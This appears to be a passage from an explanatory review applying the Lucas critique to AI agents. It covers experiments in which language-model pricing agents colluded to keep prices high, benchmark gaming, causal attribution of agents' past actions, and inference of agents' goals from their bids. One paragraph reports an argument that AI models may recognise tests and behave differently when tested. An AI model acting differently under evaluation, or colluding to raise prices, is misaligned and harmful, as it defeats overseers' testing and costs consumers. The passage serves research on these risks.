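Language models have not trained for millions of rounds against one rival, so a change of rival may harm them less. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. In each market, four firms sold similar products for 200 rounds, and a model ran each firm. Each model had an instruction to maximise long-run profit, a table of the last 20 rounds and two short notes it had written to itself. Lee ran markets with four copies of one model, markets with two copies each of two models, and one market with all four models, and repeated each 20 times.

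With four copies of the same model, the collusion index was 0.79 for Anthropic's Claude, 0.72 for Google's Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for OpenAI's GPT. The GPT firms did poorly because their average price of 2.62, above the 2.05 that would have earned the four firms the most, drove customers away.

An analyst who has data only from single-model markets could predict each mixed market by averaging. The table compares those predictions with what happened.

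| Market | Index predicted from single-model markets | Actual index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| All four models | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The predictions miss by 0.22 on average, about a fifth of the distance between competitive and joint-monopoly profit. The analyst would have underestimated the index in the three two-model markets that include Gemini, which opens at the highest price, and overestimated it in the other four markets. Across all runs, the index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The individual misses could be due to chance too. Lee reports that the market with all four models was significantly less collusive,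 but after the usual correction for seven comparisons, none of the differences is statistically significant. Results also varied widely from run to run, so 20 runs might not be enough to detect a moderate effect.

Some patterns held in every mixture. Markets that included GPT settled on stable prices in at most 5 of their 20 runs, while markets without it did so in at least 14. Gemini opened at a price of 3.00 and Claude at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. A firm sets its opening price before its rivals have done anything, so that price depends only on the model and its instructions.

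Reactions to rivals were less constant. Gemini responded to a rival's new price cut with a cut of its own 51% of the time in the first 30 rounds, but 22% afterwards. An analyst who estimated this response rate from the opening rounds would have overestimated it for the rest of the game, although no one had changed the model or its instructions.

A model's performance also depended on which models it competed against. DeepSeek had one of the lowest indices when it faced copies of itself, but it took the largest share of the profit in mixed markets because it charged slightly less than rivals that kept their prices high. Gemini did the most to keep prices up and earned less than Claude or DeepSeek. Lee also reports an earlier experiment with two-firm markets, in which pairs from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

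Evidence from real petrol stations also suggests that the effect of pricing software depends on whether competitors use it too. According to a study of Germany that Lee cites, profit margins rose when both stations in a local market of two adopted the software, but not when only one did. An analyst who studied only lone adopters would have correctly found no effect on their margins, but that finding would have been misleading about what would happen once their competitors adopted the software.

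### When one seller goes back to setting prices by hand

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) mathematically models markets with both AI and human sellers. Many sellers offer the same product at prices between 0 and 1, and the cheapest gets every customer. AI sellers can keep the price at 1 by threatening to punish anyone who undercuts them. One seller then stops using AI and sets prices by hand, using a simple "no-regret" strategy, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have.

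If the seller who switches to a no-regret strategy was earning no more than the median profit, the average market price falls to at most (ln N + 1)/N, where N is the number of sellers. With 10 sellers that is 0.33, and with 100 it is 0.06. When there are many sellers, the median profit is small because they share the same customers. The AI sellers' strategies are in equilibrium, so this seller cannot gain much by switching. Since a no-regret strategy earns a substantial part of whatever customers pay, however many competitors there are, the seller's profit can stay small only if the market price is low.

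The proof assumes that the AI sellers' strategies stay the same when someone switches. Collina and colleagues also consider AI sellers that know who has switched and adapt. The price can then remain high regardless of the number of sellers, so a regulator who relied on the first result to break up collusion could fail.

In two laboratory experiments that Collina and colleagues cite, prices rose as more sellers used algorithms. In another, markets with both humans and algorithms sometimes had lower prices than human-only markets, because humans and algorithms had difficulty coordinating. The effect of adding one more algorithm therefore seems to depend on how many sellers already use one.

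### Agents that respond to the shape of their history

In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, language-model agents played a game similar to deciding whether to attend a conference. Suppose six scholars value the trip at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each other person who attends adds 0.5 to its value, and attending costs 4.4. The scholar who values it at 3 will go if the three with higher values go, since 3 + 1.5 is more than 4.4. The scholar who values it at 2 will stay home even if those four go, since 2 + 2 is less than 4.4. If everyone works this out, they expect four people to attend, and four do.

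The experimenters gave 50 agents based on GPT-5 the same kind of problem at different prices. Without any history, the agents predicted too few participants when the price was low and too many when it was high. The experimenters then showed them the results of earlier rounds, in which prices had either moved steadily in one direction or jumped about while approaching the middle or moving away from it. Longer histories brought the agents' predictions closer together and nearer to the theoretical answer if prices had moved steadily, but the predictions tended to diverge if prices had jumped about.

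The order of past prices affected whether these agents took part. In theory it should not, because it changes neither the present price nor anyone's reasons for taking part. A relationship between price and participation estimated after a steady fall in prices may therefore not hold after an erratic period with the same average. An operator who gives an agent a longer memory might also unintentionally change how it responds. The study used mostly one family of models in a game with one correct answer, and it did not compare the agents with people in the same position.

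Small changes to an agent's instructions can have similar effects. Lee reports that in an earlier pricing experiment with GPT-4, seemingly innocuous changes to the prompt's wording altered how much the agents colluded.

### People who know the formula

Some lenders in Kenya decide on small loans by looking at how applicants use their phones. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a field experiment there that used an app to record people's phone use and pay them according to formulas based on it. Participants who knew the formula could earn more by changing how they used their phones. Formulas fitted in the usual way to past behaviour did worse than formulas designed to allow for such changes.

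Suppose a lender finds that each extra evening call predicts $2 more in weekly income, and it uses calls to decide whom to lend to. Once applicants know this, they make more calls. If everyone adds five calls, the lender overestimates every income by $10 and can subtract that amount, much as Lucas's economist could correct the constant once they knew the new inflation rate. But if students add ten calls and market traders add none, the lender overestimates only the students' incomes, by $20. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate can't correct this, because the number of calls now partly measures who has time to spare.

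Björkegren and colleagues estimated how hard it was for people to change each kind of behaviour by paying randomly chosen participants to do so. Their formulas rely less on behaviour that is easy to change. The method depends on that difficulty staying the same after a lender adopts the formula. Applicants might also try harder to get a real loan than the participants did to earn a reward from an app.

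### Test scores as targets

Goodhart's law began as a 1975 remark about statistical regularities by Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This form applies to anyone with a reason to raise a number, while the Lucas critique concerns responses to a change of policy.

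Benchmarks, the standard tests that buyers and investors use to compare models, give AI developers such a reason. Suppose users care equally about ten skills, a benchmark tests two of them, and a model's ability in each skill is the square root of the effort its developer puts into that skill.

| How the developer spends its effort | Benchmark score | Average over all ten skills |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units, spread evenly | 3.2 | 3.2 |
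| 200 units, spread evenly | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 100 units, all on the two tested skills | 7.1 | 1.4 |

As long as developers spread their effort evenly, the benchmark predicts a model's usefulness perfectly, even though it tests only a fifth of the skills. A developer who aims for the benchmark can more than double the score while making the model less than half as useful. The higher score in this example comes from real improvement at the skills the benchmark tests, not from copying test questions into the training data.

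In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. They prove that a fixed, published set of tasks gives the developer no incentive to improve on anything outside it, so it cannot guarantee the best result for society. They propose that the evaluator draw tasks at random and keep the draw secret. In the example, if the developer thinks any of the ten skills could be the one tested, spreading 100 units evenly gives an expected score of 3.2, while concentrating on two skills gives 1.4. Random testing can even encourage work on skills the evaluator does not know about, if the developer thinks they might be tested.

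This protection weakens as developers see more of the evaluator's tasks. Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society is at most 4B × m/(m + F), where F is the number of tasks that exist, m is the number the developer has seen, and B is the largest possible difference between two models on any one task. If there are 1,000 tasks and the evaluator uses 20 in each round, the limit is about 0.36B after 5 rounds. After about 17 rounds it exceeds B, which is the most society could lose in any case, so the limit is no longer informative. Using one task per round would keep the limit at about 0.07B after 17 rounds, but random variation in the scores would be about 4.5 times as large. Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to keep finding new kinds of task, because developers will eventually learn what the existing collection contains even if each round uses a fresh draw from it.

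Their results describe what a developer would do if it cared only about its score. Their experiments use partly artificial data and do not measure how developers have behaved. They also cite a growing literature on benchmark questions appearing in training data, a cruder way for scores to lose their meaning.

AI models may also respond to being tested. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that tests will provide little evidence of how a model behaves in use if the model can recognise them and act differently, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

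### How large and how regular the failures are

The measured failures range from almost nothing to a complete loss of the old relationship. They are largest when a change takes a system outside the range of its data, as with the simulated economy that gained new firms, or when the relationship depends on the habits of one partner, as with the Q-learning pairs. They are smaller when conditions stay close to those already observed, or when an algorithm reacts to little in its surroundings. These conditions help identify risky predictions but not correct them. In Lee's markets, the same method gave predictions that were too low for some mixtures and too high for others, so an analyst could not have corrected them without knowing how the particular models behave together.

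It is harder to say how often such failures happen in practice. Most of these experiments took place in simulated markets or economies, where the experimenters chose which change to make, and an experimenter interested in failure is likely to choose a change that might cause one. Estimating the frequency would require a record of the changes firms actually make to their AI agents, including the many minor ones, and predictions recorded before each change. None of these studies has such a record. The study of German petrol stations comes closest, because the owners decided when to adopt the software, and there a prediction based on the estimate from lone adopters would have been wrong.

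## Can one still say which AI agent caused a past outcome?

All of these experiments used a relationship observed under one set of conditions to predict what would happen under another. A shop owner who asks why packaging cost $15 a unit last Tuesday is instead trying to explain a past price, and the records describe the rules in force that day. It therefore seems possible to accept Lucas's argument in full and still find out how an AI agent affected that price.

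### The case that the critique spares the past

Lucas's objection applies when the rules change, and an analyst can often explain a single event without considering such a change. Suppose the purchasing agent ordered 3 extra units on Tuesday because a pallet was damaged, and the chain's accountant wants to know how the extra units affected the price. The sellers didn't know about the pallet, so they would have posted the same price if it had arrived intact. What the accountant has learned under the present rules therefore still holds.

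On this view, the critique bars predictions about new rules but does not affect claims about single past events. This is consistent with Lucas's tolerance of short-term forecasts, which also take the rules as given.

But the accountant might also ask how much the agent's rule contributed to the $15 price that Tuesday. The rule was one of the causes, because the sellers set that price after learning from earlier orders how strongly the agent responds to the index. To find out how much it contributed, the accountant needs to know what the sellers would have charged if they had learned a different rule or had never met the agent, and the records may not show that.

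| | A change to one action | A change to a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Last Tuesday | What would the price have been without the 3 extra units? | What would it have been if the chain had never used the agent? |
| Next Tuesday | What will the price be if the agent orders 10 more units without warning? | What will it be if the agent orders 10 more units every day? |

Lucas's objection applies to both questions on the right, even though one of them is about the past. It applies to a claim about a past event unless nobody else would have responded to the imagined change.

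Questions about the past have one advantage over questions about a rule no one has tried, because the market may once have been in the regime that the accountant has to imagine. If the chain kept its records from before it bought the agent, they show what sellers charged on busy days then, and the accountant can use those prices as long as little else has changed since.

### Three answers for one Tuesday

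On Tuesday the agent's rule was λ = 1 and the index stood at 10. The sellers expected 10 extra units and charged 10 + 0.5 × 10 = $15, compared with $10 on a normal day. To calculate how much of the $15 the agent caused, one subtracts the price there would have been without the agent, so the result depends on what "without the agent" means.

| Imagined Tuesday | Price per unit | Agent's share of the price | Agent's share of the bill |
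|---|---|---|---|
| No agent, and the sellers keep the price they had posted | $15 | $0 | $150 |
| No agent, and the sellers have adapted to its absence | $10 | $5 | $650 |
| A similar agent with λ = 0.8, and the sellers have adapted to it | $14 | $1 | $138 |

The last column assumes a normal order of 100 units and no unforeseen extras on Tuesday, so the chain actually paid 110 × 15 = $1,650. In the top row, the sellers have already posted their price, so cancelling the 10 extra units saves the $150 the chain would have spent on them but can't lower the price. In the middle row, the sellers know that the chain buys 100 units whatever the index is. In the bottom row, they expect 8 extra units.

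The middle and bottom rows make the same kind of comparison with different substitutes. If the sellers adapt to whatever replaces the agent, the agent's share of the price is 5 × (1 − λ′), where λ′ is the substitute's rule. Removing the agent amounts to setting λ′ at 0. This is unlikely in practice, because a chain without an AI agent would probably employ a clerk, and clerks also order more on busy days. Compared with a clerk whose λ′ is 0.5, the agent's share is $2.50.

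The sellers may also have adapted only partly. Suppose the chain had withdrawn the agent 100 days before Tuesday, and the sellers had been fitting a line to all their records. Those records would cover 100 days with the agent and 100 without. The sellers would have estimated λ at 0.5 and charged $12.50, which again gives a share of $2.50.

The shares of different causes also do not add up to the whole. The price rose by $5 on Tuesday, but it would have been $10 without the agent, on a normal day, or if the sellers did not charge more for large orders. Subtraction therefore assigns $5 to each of these three causes, or $15 in total. Dividing the $5 equally would give each about $1.67, but equal division is an accounting convention and adds no information about Tuesday.

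### A diagram with two layers

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops a formal method for distinguishing these comparisons. It starts from an ordinary causal diagram, which has a node for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For the packaging market, the nodes are the index, the order, the price and each side's profit. Arrows run from the index to the order and the price, because both sides see the index before they decide. No arrow runs from the order to the price, because the sellers post the price before the order arrives.

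Hammond and colleagues add a second layer of nodes, called mechanism variables. They place one above each decision for the rule that produces it, and one above every other quantity for the numbers that govern it, such as how often busy days occur. Each mechanism variable has an arrow down to its own decision or quantity. An arrow also runs from one mechanism variable to a party's rule if the party takes that variable into account when choosing the rule. In the packaging market, an arrow runs from the purchasing rule to the pricing rule because the sellers learn λ. If the operator also revises λ when the pricing rule changes, another arrow runs back, so this layer can contain loops. The analyst must also state how the parties choose their rules, for example that each chooses the best rule it can given the others' rules.

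The 0 and the 5 come from changes to different layers. If the accountant fixes Tuesday's order at 100 units, the change comes after everyone has chosen a rule, so Hammond and colleagues call it post-policy. No arrow leads from the order to the price, so the price stays at $15. If the accountant sets the purchasing rule to λ = 0, the change comes before the sellers choose their rule, so it is pre-policy. The sellers' pricing rule then changes, and the price falls to $10. The agent affects the price in this market only through the upper layer, so an analyst who drew only the lower layer would conclude that the agent had no effect on prices.

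*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the method to changes that only some parties know about. If a quarter of the sellers had known that the chain had withdrawn its agent, the average posted price would have been $13.75 and the agent's share $1.25.

For a question about one particular day, Hammond and colleagues adapt a standard three-step procedure. The analyst infers the unrecorded circumstances from what happened, makes the imagined change, and recalculates the outcome. If the log shows an order of 13 extra units on a day when λ was 1 and z was 10, the unforeseen part, η, was 13 − 10 = 3. An agent with λ = 0.8 would then have ordered 8 + 3 = 11. Keeping η at 3 makes the answer specific to that day rather than to busy days in general.

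This procedure is harder to apply to agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do. Suppose a refund agent approves half of all $20 claims and half of all $30 claims, and it approved Ann's claim for $20. If one random draw would have decided both cases in the same way, the agent would certainly have approved the same claim for $30. If each case has its own draw, the chance is 50%. Hammond and colleagues point out that infinitely many mechanisms would typically produce the same pattern of choices. They assume separate draws, but an analyst can't check that assumption by counting approvals, because no claim is ever for both amounts. The agent's owner could find out by saving the random numbers and running the agent again with the claim changed to $30.

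Several combinations of rules may also be stable in the same market. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a hiring system sees whether applicants went to university but not whether they work hard. If someone secretly forced an applicant to go, the applicant's expected payoff could be as high as 3.5 or as low as −1.5, depending on which combination of rules was in use. If a lottery decided who went and the firm knew this, a degree would reveal nothing about an applicant, so the firm would offer everyone a job and the expected payoff would be 4.25. For pre-policy questions about the past, the analyst must also decide which of the actual rules to keep in the imagined world. Hammond and colleagues recalculate all of them for simplicity, but they also give a procedure that keeps every rule the change could not have affected. Two people who agree on the diagram and the log could therefore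 reach different answers.

The answer can even reverse when other agents are allowed to adapt. In a model of British home insurance with two firms, Hammond and colleagues found that each firm would charge new customers £206 and renewing customers £244. A household that renewed might complain that this practice had cost it £38. But if a regulator had banned the practice and the firms had known of the ban, one firm would have charged all its customers £288 and the other £250, so the household would have paid £44 or £6 more to renew. In the model, 28% of customers never switch, and the firms earn more by charging them a high price than by competing for the rest. The Financial Conduct Authority, which proposed such a ban, had expected renewing customers to pay less. The real market has more firms and more varied customers, so the result there may differ.

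### Which parts of the market would have adapted?

Before drawing arrows between rules, the analyst needs to know which parts of the market adapt. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it 70% of the time. If the experimenter swaps the probabilities for left and right, going right finds it only 30% of the time. A mouse that learns of the change and starts going left is an agent. A rock blocking a pipe is not, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

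By this definition a thermostat alone is not an agent, since it would work the same way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that a trained AI policy with fixed weights is generally not an agent, but that its training process is.

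The distinction matters when answering the accountant by rerunning the sellers' software. Suppose a selling agent's developer has fixed its estimate of λ at 1. If the accountant reruns a copy of that agent for a Tuesday without the purchasing agent, it will still charge $15, which suggests a share of 0. That result is correct for the copy, but it doesn't show what the seller would have charged if the purchasing agent had never existed, because the developer would then have trained the software on different orders. If the seller is a language-model agent that can read about the change, a fair test requires telling it about the change.

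### Blame, repair and choice of policy

An engineer who suspects a fault can use the top row of the table to check whether the agent did something wrong on Tuesday. Since the share is 0, the engineer can stop looking for an action that pushed up that day's price. If the agent had mistakenly ordered 1,000 units, the same comparison would correctly measure the damage, because the sellers could not have expected the mistake. But it would be a poor guide to whether the chain should redesign the agent, because the sellers would respond to a new design.

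A chain that is deciding which agent to use needs an answer that includes this response and compares the agent with its actual alternatives. If the alternative is the agent with λ = 0.8, the relevant share is $1. The $5 is relevant only if the chain would otherwise order the same amount every day. Even these shares describe one past day with the index at 10, and the chain would have to consider the mix of days it expects. Choosing an agent also means choosing a rule, so Lucas's warning applies in full. The insurer in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) makes a similar choice when it fixes a pricing formula before drivers alter their cars to suit it.

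In law, the alternative used for comparison depends on what the defendant did wrong. A common test is whether the harm would have happened but for the wrongful conduct. Suppose another buyer paid the same $15 on Tuesday and sues the chain. If the chain had broken a promise not to use an AI agent, the comparison is with a market that had no such agent, and the overcharge is $5 a unit. If the chain was entitled to use an agent but set it to respond more strongly than the 0.8 a careful firm would use, the overcharge is $1. If the complaint concerns only the agent's order on Tuesday, the overcharge is zero, because that order did not raise the price. A court might also ask whether the chain could have foreseen the sellers' response, or whether the sellers' own decision to charge more relieves the chain of responsibility. The answers depend on duties and expectations, which a record of orders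 and prices doesn't show.

### Two markets with the same logs

Even when everyone agrees on the comparison, the logs may not contain enough information to make it. Suppose a second packaging market has sellers who pay no attention to the chain's agent. They charge 10 + 0.5z because all their customers are busy when the index is high, and overtime is expensive. While λ is 1, both markets produce the same prices every day and the same pattern of orders. But in the second market, removing the agent would leave Tuesday's price at $15 however long the sellers had to adapt, so the agent's share is 0 instead of 5.

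An analyst who has the index, the orders and the prices for a thousand days under λ = 1 can't tell which of the two markets produced them. Records from a time when λ was different would make this clear, because the price changes with λ in only one of the markets. The analyst could also use the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, telling a copy of a selling agent that the chain has withdrawn its agent and seeing whether the price changes.

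### Replaying and randomising AI agents' runs

Developers ask similar questions about single runs of language-model agents, which may take dozens of steps before they fail. Some analyse the log to find the step that went wrong. Others replay the run or execute part of it again after changing one step. Research on search agents has found reasons for caution about both the logs and the replays.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, studied agents that look for documents and write cited reports. They gave two language models 200 medical questions and varied whether the agent or a uniform random draw chose each document, and whether the agent or a fixed limit of ten rounds ended the search. Three repeats of each combination made 4,800 runs. They could measure directly how much the agent's choices changed the balance of evidence in the documents it read.

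Xiao and colleagues compared these measurements with an estimate from the logs. Their correction uses the logged probability of each choice to estimate what the whole pool of documents supports, including those the agent never opened. The difference between the corrected results for two search policies had a rank correlation with the measured effect of only 0.27 for one model and 0.24 for the other, where 1 would mean that the two measures ranked the questions identically. When they replayed the choices on a common sequence of queries, so that what the agent read could not affect its next search, the correlations were −0.03 and 0.09.

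These figures do not show that replay fails in general. Suppose the pool is balanced, with an average score of 0, but one policy reads documents that average +0.6 and another reads documents that average −0.1, a difference of 0.7. A perfect correction brings both results to 0, which removes the difference. Xiao and colleagues prove that any estimate that recovers the pool's average under every policy does the same. They therefore expected the low correlations, which show the risk of using a method designed for one question to answer another.

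Xiao and colleagues ran a publicly available research agent in 108 pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair had the same starting state, first query and random draws, and differed only in how supporting and opposing documents were ranked. By the fourth search, the two runs had produced different queries in 64% of pairs and had read different sequences of documents in 75%. Changing an early step and then replaying the logged queries would therefore usually have described a run that the agent would not have carried out.

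The effects also differed in how well they repeated across the three runs. On a measure where 1 means perfect repetition, the effect of letting the agent choose documents scored about 0.68, and the effect of letting it decide when to stop scored about 0.10. Since the effect of the stopping decision hardly repeats on the same question, it would be unwise to blame that decision for the conclusion of one report.

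Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, avoid replay by randomising reviews within each run. Whenever an agent proposes an action, such as cancelling a customer's order, the system randomly decides whether someone reviews it first. They stress that the effect of one review depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose an agent takes two actions, each wrong 20% of the time, and the task succeeds only if both are right. Suppose also that a review always corrects a mistake.

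| Reviews of the second action | Success without a review of the first | Success with it | Effect of reviewing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 64% | 80% | 16 points |
| Half the time | 72% | 90% | 18 points |
| Always | 80% | 100% | 20 points |

Sawarni and colleagues therefore define separate quantities for the effect of a review when later reviews remain random, its effect when no reviews follow, and the gain from a whole policy of reviewing. The gain from a policy generally can't be calculated by adding up the effects of single reviews. In the example, reviewing either action alone adds 16 points, but reviewing both adds 36. In their experiments, effects varied considerably with the kind of action and the state of the run. For example, reviews improved success for several kinds of order handling in a simulated shop.

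They suggest that developers could use such effects to attribute a failure to particular decisions. This works better for kinds of decision than for individual ones, because the estimates are averages. In the example, 36% of unreviewed runs fail, and reviewing the first action would have prevented only 16 of every 36 failures. In another 4, both actions were wrong, so correcting only one would not have helped.

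Such cases also make it hard to build benchmarks that test whether a program can find the agent at fault in the log of a multi-agent system. If two agents each made an error that was enough to cause the failure, correcting one agent at a time identifies no culprit. If the second agent was supposed to check the first agent's work and missed its error, correcting either one would have prevented the failure, so the same method identifies both. A benchmark needs a correct answer for each log, so its makers must choose a convention, such as blaming the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. A high score then shows that a program can apply that convention, which may not be the one a court or a chain of shops needs.

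For language-model agents, it may even be unclear what the logged action was. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. Suppose we want to know what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 means facing the animal. A method based on the words the agent produced makes option 2 more likely, so the cautious agent becomes reckless. Pona and colleagues instead classify the action as cautious and make the cautious options more likely in the new scene. In their tests on a text game, short biographies and online comments, this kept the agent's imagined behaviour more consistent with its actual behaviour. However, someone has to choose the categories, and a different choice could give a different answer from the same log.

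Randomising inside runs has a limit in the packaging market. Sawarni and colleagues assume that one run does not affect another. If each day is a run, the sellers break this assumption, because they carry what they learn about λ from one day to the next. Randomising the agent's order on single days would give the share of 0, like the earlier coin-toss trial. To find the 5, an experimenter would have to withdraw the agent for long enough that the sellers noticed, and the result would describe the market in those later weeks, not on that Tuesday.

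## Does anything about an AI agent stay the same when the rules change?

The two packaging markets in the last section left identical records, but their sellers had different reasons for charging what they did. One remedy, following Lucas's argument, is to find out those reasons. If people change their decisions because they are pursuing the same goals in new circumstances, an economist who knows the goals can calculate the new decisions without having observed them.

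Fernández-Villaverde (2020) argues in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* that a structural model must be explicit about preferences, technology and information sets (what each party knows when it decides). Like Daníelsson and Uthemann, he regards machine learning as a reduced-form method, but he thinks it can help estimate structural models.

In the packaging market, an economist could work out the $20 price for a day with z = 10 and λ = 2, even if λ had always been 1. It would be enough to know that the sellers want profit, that they know λ, and that overtime makes them charge 50 cents more for each extra unit they expect.

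If the sellers are AI agents, it is less clear which facts will last. Overtime costs the same whoever sets the price, but the preference is now the software's goal, and the firm can replace the software. Researchers have looked for something constant in the agent's goal, its model's fixed weights, and the preferences it expresses when questioned.

### Inferring a goal from low regret

When someone searches the web, advertisers bid for places near the results. The search engine ranks the advertisers by their bid multiplied by a score, and an advertiser pays only if someone clicks its ad. The records show bids, clicks and payments, but not what a click is worth to the advertiser.

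Economists usually infer an advertiser's value from its bids by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which every bid is already the best reply to the others. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, considered this unrealistic for a market where new campaigns start every day and the platform runs experiments. They assume only that advertisers learn well enough to have little regret. An advertiser's regret is how much more it would have earned, on average, by always using the single bid that was best in hindsight. The analyst does not need to know which learning algorithm an advertiser uses.

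For every alternative bid, low regret requires that

v × (extra clicks) ≤ (extra cost) + ε,

where v is the value of a click and ε is the most regret the analyst allows. In words, the clicks that the advertiser passed up were not worth much more than they would have cost. The table applies the condition to an advertiser with two alternatives.

| Alternative | Extra clicks | Extra cost | What it implies if ε = 0 | What it implies if ε = 2 |
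|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid more | 10 | 30 | v is at most 3.0 | v is at most 3.2 |
| Bid less | −10 | −20 | v is at least 2.0 | v is at least 1.8 |

With ε = 2, the value of a click lies between 1.8 and 3.2. Sometimes no value fits unless ε is larger. If bidding more would have gained the 10 clicks for only 20, and bidding less would have saved 30, then with ε = 0, v would have to be both at most 2 and at least 3. The smallest ε that allows any value is 5, which gives v = 2.5. An advertiser like this may still be learning, or may have a different goal from the one the analyst assumes.

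We can use an estimate of v to predict what advertisers will do under rules that nobody has tried. Suppose the search engine introduces a minimum price per click. An advertiser whose value lies between 1.8 and 3.2 will keep bidding if the minimum is 1.50 and will leave if it is 3.50. If the minimum is 2.50, we cannot tell from the data which it will do. A line fitted to past bids could not give us any of these predictions, because the records contain no bids made under a minimum price. The predictions assume that v stays the same when the minimum is introduced.

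Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of Microsoft Bing data. They chose nine accounts from one industry that changed their bids up to several times an hour, which suggests that software was bidding. For each advert, they inferred the value that required the least regret. On average, advertisers bid about 60% of the inferred value. About 30% of the adverts needed practically no regret. For the others, the regret was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40% of what the best single bid would have earned, and Nekipelov and colleagues think many of these advertisers were still learning how to bid.

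Bids for a few adverts appeared to exceed the value of a click. One proposed explanation is that a market shock changed that value during the week, although the method treats it as a supposedly structural parameter that stays fixed. The value of a click can change even if the bidding software pursues the same goal throughout. If 5% of clicks lead to a sale with a $50 margin, a click is worth $2.50, but if a rival's discount cuts the share to 4%, a click is worth $2.

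Nobody outside the firms knew the true values, so the Bing data could not show whether the inferences were right. To find out, Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, ran a controlled ad auction with human players. Assuming low regret gave estimates at least as accurate as assuming equilibrium. Players who placed a high value on winning did minimise their regret, but those with low values bid far too much, so an analyst who assumed low regret would probably overestimate their values. Bidding software may have biases of its own, which an experiment with people can't reveal.

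A stronger assumption about how bidders learn makes the method easier to apply across markets. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) assumes that advertisers use a particular learning algorithm and infers their values on that basis, whatever the auction format. But the inference depends on the algorithm, which a firm can change.

### From advertisers to AI sellers

Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, extend the approach to AI agents that set prices. They assume that each seller's regret disappears in the long run, and they prove that average behaviour then approaches a known set of outcomes. Average behaviour may keep changing within that set forever, so the method works even if the market never settles, and Soros doubted that markets do. However, the data yield only a range of possible costs for the sellers, not a single figure.

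They used the method on Swappa, an online marketplace for used smartphones, and concentrated on the largest sellers, who are the most likely to use pricing software. They estimated that these sellers' costs were $56 to $90 below prices on centralised platforms and that their markups averaged $21 to $51 per phone.

Lomys and Magnolfi say the method mainly suits markets with many independent sellers, because a few algorithms may learn to keep prices high together. Suppose two sellers of the same phone each charge $300 and split the customers, and the phone costs them $200. Either could have nearly doubled its sales by charging $299 if its rival had stayed at $300, so both have a lot of regret. An analyst who assumes they have none will conclude that the phone costs at least $298. The Q-learning pairs that kept prices high in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* would cause this mistake.

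Even when the assumption holds, an agent's choices may show little more than which option it likes best. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that an observer of a low-regret learner can learn which action is best for it, but cannot in general learn how much it values the others. Suppose a purchasing agent tries suppliers A, B and C and settles on A. If a new rule bans A, the observer can't tell whether the agent will switch to B or C. The auction was easier to analyse because the analyst knew the formula for the advertiser's profit and lacked only one number.

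Abdel Sadek and colleagues infer more from an agent that sometimes chooses worse options, but less often the worse they are. If it places 60% of its orders with supplier A, 30% with B and 10% with C, an observer can infer how it ranks the suppliers and how large the gaps between them are. If A is then banned, under the same assumption B would get 75% of the orders and C 25%. This prediction depends on the agent's pattern of mistakes as well as its goal, and both have to stay the same after the ban.

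*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) considers an observer who can pay agents according to what they do. If the purchasing agent switches from A to B once the bonus on each order from B reaches $3, then A was worth about $3 more to it than B. The bonus creates variation that ordinary records lack.

### A model with fixed weights

Once a developer stops adjusting a model's weights, the model always assigns the same probabilities to its possible outputs when given the same text and settings. A new rule can affect it only by changing its inputs, so in one sense its behaviour is invariant to every change of policy.

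An analyst can know that the function is fixed without knowing how it responds to unfamiliar inputs. Suppose two AI selling agents, both with fixed weights, charge $10 plus 50 cents for each extra unit they expect, but one of them never charges more than $16. The records come from λ = 1 and an index between 0 and 10, so no recorded price exceeds $15 and the two agents look the same. If the operator announces λ = 2, the agent without the cap charges $20 on the busiest day and the other charges $16, although neither has changed. The transformers in *DSGE as a Structured World Model* failed in a similar way when the economy moved outside their training data while their weights stayed fixed.

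The owner could discover the $16 limit by giving a copy of the agent an expected order of 20 extra units, but only if someone thinks of that test. A new regime may also bring inputs nobody tried, such as messages from a purchasing agent that has started to bargain.

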